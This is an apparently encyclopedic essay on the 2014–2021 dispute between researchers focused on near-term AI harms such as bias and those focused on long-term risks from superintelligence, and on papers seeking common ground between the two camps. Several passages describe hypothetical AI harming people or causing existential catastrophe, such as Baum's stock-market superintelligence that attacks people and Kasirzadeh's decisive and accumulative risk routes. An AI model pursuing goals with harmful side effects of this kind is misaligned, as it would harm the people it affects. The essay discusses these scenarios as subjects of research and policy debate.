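# The case for common ground between near-term and long-term AI concerns: academic papers of 2018 to 2020

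## The dispute over near-term and long-term AI, and the papers that answered it

Researchers who study the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have often divided their subject into near-term and long-term concerns. Near-term concerns, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, come from AI systems that are already in use or soon will be. Long-term concerns are problems that people expect from much more capable AI in the future, or effects of AI that last for a very long time. In the mid-2010s, people focused on each set of concerns argued in public over which deserved the attention. Between 2018 and early 2021, a few authors, several at Cambridge or Oxford, replied that the two sides shared problems, methods and some policy interests.

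### The two sets of concerns

Algorithmic bias is the usual example of a near-term concern. It occurs when a computer system's outputs systematically disadvantage one group of people, often because the system's data reflect an existing inequality. Many American judges use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. *There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (2016), by the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford and the law professor Ryan Calo, cited an investigation of such software by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that it mistakenly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A mistaken flag can lead to a harsher sentence, so the harm falls on identifiable people and journalists can count it.

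The long-term concerns centre on machines that did not exist when the dispute began. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. Superintelligence means a machine much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including social skill and scientific creativity. Seth Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) imagined a superintelligence built to work on the stock market that ends up physically attacking people. The violence is a side effect, which its designers failed to rule out, of the machine being very good at reaching its goal, and it need not involve any hatred. Nobody can count such cases, so the concern rests on an argument about what a very capable system would do, and much of the quarrel was over how far to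 trust such arguments.

### The exchanges of 2014 to 2016

Concern about long-term AI is about as old as the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. Early researchers expected human-level AI soon, but it did not come. According to Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, most of the field then turned to narrow systems for single tasks, and talk of general intelligence became a little disreputable. Baum called the two resulting camps "futurists" and "presentists", names that later authors adopted. Futurists want attention to go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term, while presentists want it to go to existing and near-term AI. Baum presented the division as a generalisation,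 since some experts hold both views.

Two developments sharpened the division. Deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data, began to produce working products. This raised interest in present systems and made the old predictions look less fanciful. Then in 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent machine might be disastrous and that people should start on the problem well in advance. By December, the book and remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had prompted widespread media discussion of the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014).

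Many people who built AI systems found this exasperating. Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, explained why in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution on a colonised Mars some centuries from now, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought human-level AI would need quite different algorithms. As evidence, he cited machine translation programs, which had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did.

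Ng used the comparison again in March 2016, at a conference in San Francisco, the day after a Google program had won at the board game Go. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one. He was worried about employment. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested that governments might pay people to study. His position assumes that the danger is very distant and that nobody can do useful work on it beforehand. The second assumption matters more, because if early work could reduce a distant danger, there would still be a reason to start.

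Crawford objected on different grounds. In her June 2016 New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, she called the alarm over superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Warnings from Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences, she wrote, while developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that decide how companies categorise people and advertise to them. In a later passage, which Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat. For people who already faced marginalisation or bias, "the threats are here". Her first point is that attention to the distant danger is lost to the near one. Her second is about who gets to decide which danger matters most,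 and it would hold even if the two fields had never competed for money.

The article with Calo, which *Nature* published that October, repeated the charge of distraction but also made a more specific complaint. The two had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI between May and July, and came away convinced that there was no agreed method for assessing how AI systems affect the people subject to them over time, although hospitals and courts were already using such systems. In one of their cases, a program that predicted which patients would develop complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations, but advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though asthma puts pneumonia patients at high risk. The program had learned from the records of people who had needed further care, and asthma patients rarely appeared in them because the hospital sent them straight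 to intensive care. An engineer looking only at the program would have had trouble finding the error, because it came from hospital routine.

Crawford and Calo found three habitual responses to problems like this. Companies comply with rules and best practice, designers try to build users' values into a product, and commentators run thought experiments. Crawford and Calo counted superintelligence as one of these thought experiments, along with the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. They granted that all three responses have value but judged them insufficient even together. Their proposal, "social-systems analysis", would bring in law, sociology, anthropology and other disciplines at every stage from conception to regulation, and would also ask whether a given system should be built at all.

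Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, addressed the question with a survey. In March 2016, the main American scholarly society for AI asked 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf, which was when we will achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and 80 replied. AI Impacts gives the details in *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
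| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and on that basis concluded that few experts in the field saw AI as a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine on 2 November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni was rebutting a claim Bostrom never made, since Bostrom expressly says in *Superintelligence* that he is not predicting an imminent breakthrough. They also pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows only about dates, not about danger. Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers also asked about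 danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. The two surveys agreed on dates. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was startled to find his answer used as evidence that he was not worried.

They rejected the inference from "not soon" to "not a risk". By that reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also warned about confident forecasts. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

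Dafoe and Russell were right on the logic. In Etzioni's table, only the share who answered "never" bears on whether there is a risk at all, and that was a quarter. The other three quarters expected superintelligence to arrive some day. Their reply did less to meet Ng's second premise, that early work would achieve nothing. They held that it was important to start early, but their short article left little room to explain what early work would involve. Etzioni's response was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the remaining disagreement to be resolved with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) later thought, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, that the two sides had argued about dates but really disagreed about how important and tractable work on the problem was at the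 time.

### The papers

Baum's *Bulletin* article, published during the dispute on 6 October 2016, had already argued that some measures would serve both sides. The full paper went online in 2017. In January 2018, Viktoriya Krakovna responded directly to the charge of distraction in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* She was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. Krakovna (2018) asked what the two kinds of work were competing for, if they were in conflict.

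Krakovna considered three resources: media attention, funding and talent. She conceded the point about media attention almost entirely. Coverage of superintelligence had been alarmist and harmful, and she would have been happy to see it stop and leave the airtime to present systems. She compared funding to two growing pies with little overlap. Donors such as Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-making organisation, gave to research on advanced AI because it interested them, and would be unlikely to pay for safety work unrelated to it. The long-term safety field was still tiny and drew different people, since someone who cares mainly about social justice will more likely choose to work on algorithmic bias. Krakovna gave no figures for money or staff, so her post is best read as the testimony of a well-placed insider. It also doesn't address Crawford's other point, about who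 chooses which danger to focus on.

Academic papers followed over the next three years. The new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* invited a contribution from Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led two neighbouring research centres in Cambridge; Ó hÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wrote a two-page comment, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), by Parson, Re and colleagues, a group of law scholars in Los Angeles, described two clusters of research on AI's impacts, which differed in time horizon and in the expected scale of effects. Baum returned to the subject with *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). The philosopher Iason Gabriel, at DeepMind, wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which is more about a question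 both camps face than about the dispute itself. The last of these papers, *Bridging the gap* by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, came out in January 2021 but belongs with the work of 2020.

| Date | Authors | Institution | Venue | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online 2017, print 2018 | Baum | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | *AI & Society* | Presentists and futurists should unite around concern for AI's effects on society |
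| January 2018 | Krakovna | DeepMind; Future of Life Institute | *Deep Safety* blog and the institute's website | Present and future safety work hardly compete, and each can support the other |
| 2019 | Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | *Nature Machine Intelligence* | The split is a mistake, because what people do now affects long-term outcomes |
| February 2019 | Parson and colleagues | UCLA School of Law | AI PULSE Papers | Research gathers at two extremes and neglects the range between them |
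| February 2020 | Prunkl and Whittlestone | Universities of Oxford and Cambridge | Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, New York | "Near-term" and "long-term" run four separate dimensions together |
| May 2020 | Baum, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | *Information* | AI between today's systems and AGI is a subject for both camps |
| 2020 | Gabriel | DeepMind | *Minds and Machines* | Aligning AI with human values needs principles that people of different moral views can accept |
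| January 2021 | Stix and Maas, *Bridging the gap* | Eindhoven University of Technology; University of Cambridge | *AI and Ethics* | The camps can agree on policies without agreeing on the reasons |

### Three kinds of claim

"Common ground" covers several different assertions in these papers, and an author may pass from one to another within a page.

In some passages, Baum and Krakovna assert that near-term and long-term AI problems are the same. Baum compared the stock-market superintelligence with a military drone that is programmed to kill terrorists but also kills civilians. In both cases, a machine with one goal does damage that its designers did not want, and avoiding such side effects is a single unsolved technical problem. Krakovna likewise counted interpretability (the study of why a system gives the output it does) and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a system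 fail) among the shared problems. To establish such a claim, one has to describe the problem in terms that fit both machines, and then show that a remedy for the weaker one has some chance of working on the stronger.

Other passages assert that work on one set of concerns helps with the other, which can be true even if the problems have nothing in common. For example, a government that hires engineers to write rules for self-driving cars will have engineers on staff when more powerful systems arrive. This is a claim about cause and effect, and the abstract of *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* makes it in both directions: research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could change long-term outcomes, and those who work on present problems could use the other camp's forecasting and contingency planning. The help might be considerable in one direction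 and slight in the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

The third claim is that the camps can cooperate while still disagreeing. Stix and Maas base their case on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a concrete decision but disagree about the deeper reasons for it. A civil-rights lawyer and a researcher worried about superintelligence might both support a law that requires outside testing of AI systems, without having to believe that their problems are alike or that solving one would help solve the other.

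The claims also answer different objections. If the problems are the same, Ng's complaint is much weaker, because people can work productively on the distant danger by working on current systems. If work on one side helps the other, the two need not be rivals in the way the charge of distraction implies. It is less clear which claim answers Crawford's remark about affluent white men and their predators, which concerns whose dangers come first. Two camps can cooperate on a testing law without settling that question.

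## Baum's proposal to regroup researchers by concern for society

Baum wrote *Reconciliation Between Factions* because he thought futurists and presentists were putting energy into disputes with each other that they could have put into things they agreed about. He tried to explain how each faction came to its views, without saying which was right, and then proposed a different way to divide allies from opponents.

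### The roots of the two factions

Baum found two kinds of futurist. One kind wants to build a machine with general intelligence because it would be a great intellectual achievement. Few AI researchers pursue this, and those who do accept that their work may have little immediate use. Ben Goertzel, who is one of them, says most also believe that creating a broadly capable mind is a different kind of task from creating a system for one job, and needs different research.

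The other futurists start from ethics. If all human lives count equally, then arguably future lives count as much as present ones. There could be many more future lives, so the long-run effects of an action may matter most. Economists had reasoned this way about saving since the 1920s. The argument applies to AI only with a further factual premise, that some future AI could change the course of civilisation, for instance by killing everyone. Even a small probability of such an event would then deserve attention, however distant it is. On this view, AI of this kind competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming, and biased software hardly counts.

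Baum admitted that this can seem harsh. Racial bias in the software that judges use harms people now, but it may have little effect on the far future, in which case it is a low priority under the long-term ethic. He noted the irony that the same principle, that human lives have equal worth, leads some people to oppose racial bias and others to give it low priority.

Baum described the presentists' motives as more ordinary. Most are practical people who like to work on actual systems and distrust speculation. They also worry about respectability, since the field has been through several cycles of hype and disappointment. Scientific norms reinforce this focus on the present. The US National Science Foundation judges funding proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", and scientists often treat the second as less important. Claims about AI in the distant future are hard to test,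 so they have little intellectual merit by this standard, however large the effects on society might be. The same norm leads many researchers to regard the social effects of their own systems as somebody else's job. Presentists who do take up social effects find a ready audience, because politicians and the public also care mostly about the near term.

Baum based these descriptions on his reading and his dealings with both factions. He did not survey anyone or estimate how many people hold each view.

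### Societalists and intellectualists

Both the near-term and long-term factions include people who think AI should be developed for its impacts on society, whom Baum called societalists, and people who think it should be developed for its own sake, whom he called intellectualists. Combining these labels with the older division gives four groups.

| | Intellectualist | Societalist |
|---|---|---|
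| Futurist | Researchers who want to build general intelligence as an achievement | People concerned that AI could redirect civilisation, such as Bostrom |
| Presentist | Most researchers who work on narrow systems | People concerned with discrimination or military robots, such as Crawford |

The public dispute was between researchers focused on near-term AI and those focused on long-term AI. Baum wanted people to argue instead about whether AI researchers should try to benefit society, and he sided with the societalists, who think they should. He argued that AI researchers are not above the law or morality, and that everyone has a responsibility to help society. He acknowledged that not everybody accepts this and did not attempt a fuller defence. He added that societalists can do work of high intellectual merit.

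As an example, Baum rewrote the opening of Crawford's New York Times op-ed, which had called the alarm over superintelligence a distraction, in terms that Crawford and Bostrom could both endorse. In his version, prominent people celebrate AI as a triumph of science, AI research attracts money and conferences, and the celebration distracts from the problems that AI creates for society. He lists these problems as inequality at work and in the courts, the safety of medical products and self-driving cars, the ethics of military uses and, last, some chance of a threat to humanity's existence.

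The rewriting also has drawbacks. Crawford named Musk and Bostrom, but Baum doesn't name his celebrants, and it is hard to tell how many researchers hold the view he gives them. Baum also drops Crawford's sentence about sexism and racism in machine-learning algorithms, leaving only the milder word "inequality". Readers who agreed with Crawford because of that sentence might not consider the new passage an improvement.

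### Three shared activities

Baum proposed that near-term and long-term societalists work together on social norms, technical research and policy. The norms matter most to his plan because he expected them to draw people into technical research and policy work.

A norm in this sense is a shared expectation about what researchers do. Baum thought changing the expectations of a whole community was more effective than persuading its members one at a time. Stuart Russell had already called on the field to stop building "pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make the consequences part of how researchers define their job. Baum assumed that researchers who try to help society generally succeed.

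Baum advised starting with near-term issues such as discrimination and the safety of medical AI, because it is easier to persuade people to care about issues that do not depend on speculative machines. Later research offers some support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They were interested in mobilising the public, however, and AI researchers may react differently.

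Baum gave two reasons why near-term norms would help with long-term AI. First, norms last. Today's long-term AI may one day be near-term AI, and if researchers still expect one another to care about social effects by then, they will turn to the effects of the new systems. He pointed out that norms against slavery, racism and sexism have proved durable, even though none of the three has disappeared. Second, ethical reflection tends to spread. Researchers who begin to ask whom their work affects may come to ask about future generations, which is how many people became futurists.

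Both reasons are plausible, but Baum supported them only with comparisons. The norm against slavery is backed by law, while a professional habit usually is not. The second reason also reverses the path his ethical futurists took. They started with the long-term future and then came to AI, whereas a researcher who starts with bias in a product could reflect on it for a whole career without ever considering the far future.

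The technical research would deal with faults that any AI might have, such as harmful side effects. Baum argued that policy work on near-term rules builds expertise. Legal scholars had already begun to learn the technical details of AI, and governments that regulate it need staff who understand it. He pointed to American fellowships that place scientists and engineers in government temporarily, and wanted permanent posts as well. The obstacle is pay, since companies offer AI experts far more than governments do. In his earlier *Bulletin* article, Baum had also blamed the libertarian outlook of much of the technology world and the weak tradition of policy work in computer science, compared with biotechnology or nuclear engineering. He hoped that strong societalist norms would persuade some experts to accept the lower salary.

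Baum added that some policies could apply to AI of any generation. Institutions for governing AI might outlast the systems they were set up for, and a law written in general terms would not go out of date as the technology changed. His example is an instruction to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. However, such a law would give a regulator little help in deciding which of two designs is more beneficial.

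### The NeurIPS impact statements

Two years after Baum's paper appeared in print, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, tried to establish roughly the kind of norm he wanted. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every author to include a statement on the potential broader impact of the work, covering its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, both positive and negative. The rule resembled a 2018 proposal by the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues for changing peer review, but it is still a fair test of Baum's idea because NeurIPS asked a whole research community at once to consider the effects of its work.

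The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a panel of ethics advisers. The call also listed AI safety, fairness and privacy under one subject heading, "Social Aspects of ML" (machine learning). At the December conference, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) ran a workshop called *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. The organisers included Russell as well as Deborah Raji and Solon Barocas, who are known for work on bias, so the new rule drew interest from both camps.

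Not everyone concerned with long-term AI welcomed the requirement. When Ofer (2020) posted it on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai, another contributor, asked whether the moral outlook behind it was a stepping stone to something better, as Baum's argument requires, or would collapse after doing a lot of damage.

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, hoped for much the same effect as Baum. They wrote that broader impact requirements could in time produce a generation of researchers who had thought hard about impacts and chose their projects accordingly. They also feared that researchers would come to see ethics as a box to tick. An earlier British experiment gave some support to this fear. A research council had asked nanoscientists applying for a grant to list their projects' risks, including risks to society. Most applicants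 wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Some later said in interviews that they had felt unequipped for the task.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the 2020 conference accepted. The median length was 138 words. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and covered topics including misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10 percent of papers opted out. The share was 25 percent in theory, so most theorists wrote a statement even though they were allowed not to. Statements averaged 4.6 words for positive effects and 3.6 for negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call this count a crude proxy.

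Abuhamad (2020) and Claudel Rheault surveyed authors about their broader impact statements for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

The topics of the statements bear on Baum's second reason, that reflection spreads to the long term. Ashurst and colleagues report that, in a sample of 300 statements, 24 percent dealt with bias, 21 percent with robustness and reliability, 19 percent with privacy, 10 percent each with the environment and interpretability, and 6 percent with labour. Robustness and interpretability interest people in both camps, but none of these themes is specific to more capable future AI. Some authors considered only immediate effects, in one case those of the next six months. This is weak evidence against Baum, because he described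 a change that would take years and the statements come from a single conference. A proper test would need to follow the same researchers over time.

The ethics review had more effect than the statements. Prunkl and colleagues report that the conference rejected four of the 13 papers sent to the advisers and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

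The separate statement lasted one year. When the conference announced it, Michael Littman, speaking for the organisers in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* (2020), had expected norms for it to form "over the next several conferences". But in March 2021 the new programme chairs replaced it with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. On the checklist, authors indicated whether they had discussed any potential negative societal impacts, and "no" was an acceptable answer. Any discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

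Specific questions seem to have worked better than general ones. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment (2023)* examined NeurIPS papers that had used paid online workers. In 2020, 12 percent of them disclosed what the workers earned. The 2021 checklist included a direct question about pay, and disclosure rose sharply. It also included a question about approval by an ethics board, but the increase in disclosure of approval was not significant.

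The checklist was still in force in 2026. Under the current NeurIPS handbook (2026), authors need no section on broader impacts but should consider possible negative effects. The conference's code of ethics names eight areas of particular concern, including discrimination, surveillance and safety. The safety entry covers harm through side effects, Baum's own example of a shared problem, but no entry specifically addresses AI more capable than today's. NeurIPS also still recruits ethics reviewers. Other conferences have taken up the idea. The main computer vision conference adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022).

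Some authors do no more than answer the question. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" to the checklist question on broader impacts, explaining that its introduction briefly mentions a benefit and that the paper does not address negative effects. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist as long and tedious, and argues that such lists lead researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy. Baum was right that a norm of this kind can last, at least for six years, but the current version requires much less of researchers than the 2020 rule did.

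### Whether one concern crowds out the other

If Crawford was right that talk of extinction makes people care less about biased software, Baum's coalition would harm one of its own causes by campaigning on both subjects.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect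 the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

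| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
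| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one of the seven effects on worry about immediate harm was negative, though all seven should be if the headlines distracted people from it. That effect, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make the public care less about present harms in the short run.

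*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, treats the result as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Her caution is justified, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both. The participants also did not choose their headlines, so the experiments do not show which stories editors print. Crawford had complained about money and conferences, and the study did not examine the people who allocate those. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals,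 and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

To settle that, someone would have to examine grants, parliamentary hearings and regulators' staffing over several years, and estimate what they would have looked like without the talk of extinction. Estimating that is difficult. Critics say, for example, that such talk feeds hype and investment and so draws attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the release of ChatGPT increased investment, which led to more concern about existential risk. If figures supported Krakovna's claim about separate donors, that would answer much of the worry about funding.

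### Setting priorities among societalists

Another objection to Baum's plan is that a shared concern for society is not enough to settle priorities when money or attention is limited. A foundation might be able to fund either an audit of sentencing software or research on controlling superintelligence, but not both. Both applicants are societalists in Baum's sense, so the label gives the foundation no reason to prefer one of them.

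Baum expected that societalists would always disagree about which impacts to focus on, and he called this "normal ethical and political debate". People in politics disagree about what matters most but still look for shared interests, trade favours and compromise. He advised starting with activities that need no compromise, such as those on his list.

This is a reasonable answer for a coalition with a limited purpose. Members of a political party disagree about spending and still campaign together. But it doesn't settle the dispute between Crawford and the futurists, and Baum's own account of the long-term ethic suggests that it will be hard to bargain over. Someone who thinks near-term harms are trivial beside the fate of all future people will support work on them mainly to recruit researchers, and those who work on the harms may resent that. Ordinary politics also decides between priorities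 through elections and budget votes. Private donors to long-term research face neither, so Crawford's complaint about who chooses the dangers still stands.

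## The argument that present decisions shape long-term outcomes

Baum had suggested in passing that norms and institutions might outlast the AI systems that prompted them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this kind of persistence central to *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. If it is real, even someone who cares only about long-term outcomes has to follow today's decisions. The long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans would also help people working on near-term concerns.

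They conclude only that each group has "good reasons to take seriously" the other's work. It does not follow that the two sets of concerns are equally important, or that a foundation should divide its money in any particular way. The strength of those reasons depends on how much of what people decide now will still be in place in the long term.

Social scientists use the term "path dependence" for the tendency of early choices to persist and limit later ones. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. Other layouts are possible, but typists have learned QWERTY and manufacturers build for those typists, so it stays. Early choices about AI could persist for several reasons, some better supported by evidence than others.

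### How early choices persist

Laws last partly because governments hire staff to enforce them and companies spend money on complying with them. By the time someone proposes to replace a law, some people's jobs depend on it and some firms do not want to pay for compliance twice. International bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI last partly for the same reasons. Definitions also spread from one institution to another. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the European Union (EU) took the definition of an AI system in its AI Act from the non-binding AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. That definition is now part of a law enforced with fines.

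Framings persist because officials tend to look for solutions that fit the terms they use to describe a problem. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) traces one such term, "general purpose AI systems", which hardly anyone wrote about before the EU began work on the Act. The term then became central to the law, and companies had to work out whether it covered them. In a 2022 survey of European start-ups, 13 per cent were not sure. If terms settle this quickly, there may be little time to influence them, as Stix and Maas argued.

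Rivalries between countries can harden too, because each side's reaction gives the other a reason to continue. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) pointed out that Western alarm about China's AI plans could feed an arms race whether or not the alarm is justified. A race makes international agreements harder to reach and tempts developers to cut corners on safety. If they are still doing so when someone builds AGI, the result could be catastrophic.

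The long-term camp may have contributed to competition and investment in AI. A *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations and encourages investment. The effect of such talk is hard to separate from that of ordinary commercial and military interest. But if the editorial is right, the way people talk about distant AI is one of the present choices with long-term effects.

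Technical directions have a more mixed record. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expected the successes and failures of current systems to affect how people eventually design AGI. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) gives some idea of how long a technical approach lasts. From the mid-2000s or earlier, developers trained a new model on labelled data for each task. In the early 2010s they began training a large network once and adapting it to further tasks. Since about 2020 they have built foundation models, trained on enormous amounts of data, which other people adapt to a wide range of products.

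The dominant approach therefore changed twice in less than twenty years, and a safety method that worked only for the models of 2008 would be of little use now. But foundation models still rely on the adaptation technique of the 2010s. The newest approach may also make early choices matter more, because when many products depend on one model, a flaw in that model can reach all of them.

### Present harms as a cause of later ones

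Present AI could affect the long term even if no current law or method survives, because the damage it does now could leave societies less able to deal with later dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen made this case using two terms from the philosopher Toby Ord. An existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a collapse without recovery and permanent tyranny. An existential risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to it. The usual example is war between great powers, which might not end civilisation but could push governments towards nuclear or biological weapons.

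Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI was already a risk factor in 2022. Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and they tune it to keep people's attention, which favours material that makes people angry. If voters become more polarised as a result, their representatives will be less willing to compromise, and laws against serious dangers will be harder to pass. Controlling a pandemic also requires people to trust the authorities enough to accept quarantine and vaccination, and false claims about COVID-19 spread widely on social media. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also doubted that stable democracies would protect people's rights when using more powerful surveillance systems, because even these countries often fail to do so with current ones.

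None of this requires AGI, so the argument appeals to people who distrust speculation about it. But this is a position paper, and its authors call their central claim a hypothesis. They mapped the causal routes without estimating their strength and deliberately left out AI's benefits, so the map cannot show whether AI raises existential risk on balance. The routes are also long. The one through polarisation has at least four steps, and researchers still disagree about how much social media algorithms contribute to polarisation.

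*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) went further and argued that the accumulated harms could themselves be the catastrophe. The paper criticized the habit of treating social harms and existential risks as separate subjects. In 2023, for instance, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on bias, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

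Kasirzadeh replied that an existential catastrophe could come about by two routes. On the decisive route, an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's capacity to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
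|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligence with harmful goals | Many AI systems, each with limited local effects |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose troubles then make one another worse |
| Course | A sudden catastrophe | Gradual weakening, with some recoveries, before a final shock |
| Oversight that suits it | Central, international control of advanced AI | Many bodies that monitor separate sectors and share what they find |

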